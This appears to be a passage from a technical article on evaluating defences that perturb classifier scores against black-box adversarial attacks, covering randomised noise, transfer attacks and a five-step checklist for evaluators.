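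The noise that RND adds can change the label of an image near the boundary between two classes, so some adversarial examples may stop working. An evaluator has to measure how many do.

Randomness inside a model can also make it seem more robust than it is. A randomised ensemble by Boytsov and colleagues kept about 91% accuracy under AutoAttack's gradient attacks and Square Attack, but only about 18% under a transfer attack.

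### Which attackers matter

Supporters of these defences argue that a deployed service only has to resist realistic attackers. Qin and colleagues point out that outsiders usually lack the model's weights and may be unable to get the training data needed to build a good surrogate. Adversarial training resists stronger attackers, but it takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy. Qin and colleagues' adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50 was 61.6% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 73.0% for the ordinary model with RND. A defence that makes an attack take ten times as many queries makes it ten times as expensive. Services can also monitor queries for signs of an attack.

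This argument is reasonable for a service whose main threat is score-based attacks, but evaluators object that attackers don't have to use the scores. Fu and colleagues and Dashtbani and colleagues both acknowledge that their defences do nothing against attacks that read only the predicted label. Such attacks usually need far more queries, so forcing attackers to use them is still a benefit.

Transfer attacks are a more serious problem, because they can avoid searching on the target. Qin and colleagues left them out of their tests. In *RobustBlack*, one transfer attack succeeded against an ordinary ResNet-50 on 90% of images, at a smaller radius than these defence papers used. A defence that preserves labels would not have stopped any of those examples. But the surrogates were trained on the same kind of data as the target, so the danger is greatest for models trained on public datasets.

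A service could also return only labels, which would stop score-based attacks without misleading anyone about the model's confidence. Altering scores is therefore worthwhile only if customers need some measure of confidence, and those are the customers whom distorted scores harm. A paper that proposes altering scores should compare that defence with returning only labels.

### What an evaluator should run

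Five checks separate a disrupted search from a robust model:

1. **Submit the same image many times.** If the scores vary, the defence is random, and the spread shows how much averaging the attack needs. Identical scores don't rule out a fixed false curve.
2. **Average the scores.** Try several numbers of readings, since too few leave noise and too many use up the budget. The attack should also measure its current best image again from time to time, so that one lucky reading can't block all later progress. AutoAttack's version for randomised models leaves out Square Attack, so this test needs a separate run.
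3. **Remove the defence.** Attack the underlying model, save the adversarial examples and submit them to the defended service. If the defence preserves labels, all of them should still work.
4. **Run white-box and transfer attacks.** Use the underlying model's true gradients, and include any front end that might hide them, as in the earlier test for gradient masking.
5. **Design an attack for this defence.** For a false curve, try to recover the true margin from the published formula. Run the new attack on the undefended model too. If it fails there, its failure on the defended model means little.

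Random labels can also make an attack look too strong. RND with a standard deviation of 0.02 caused the WideResNet-50 to misclassify 4.2% of unaltered images that it had previously classified correctly. A search that stops at the first wrong label may therefore stop at an image that the model classifies correctly on the next query. The evaluator should submit each finished image repeatedly and report how often the model misclassifies it.

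Evaluations of these defences should state the attack, the query limit and the success rate, for example "Square Attack succeeded on 43% of images within 10,000 queries". Calling the other 57% "robust accuracy" would be misleading if adversarial examples made on the undefended model also fool the defended one.
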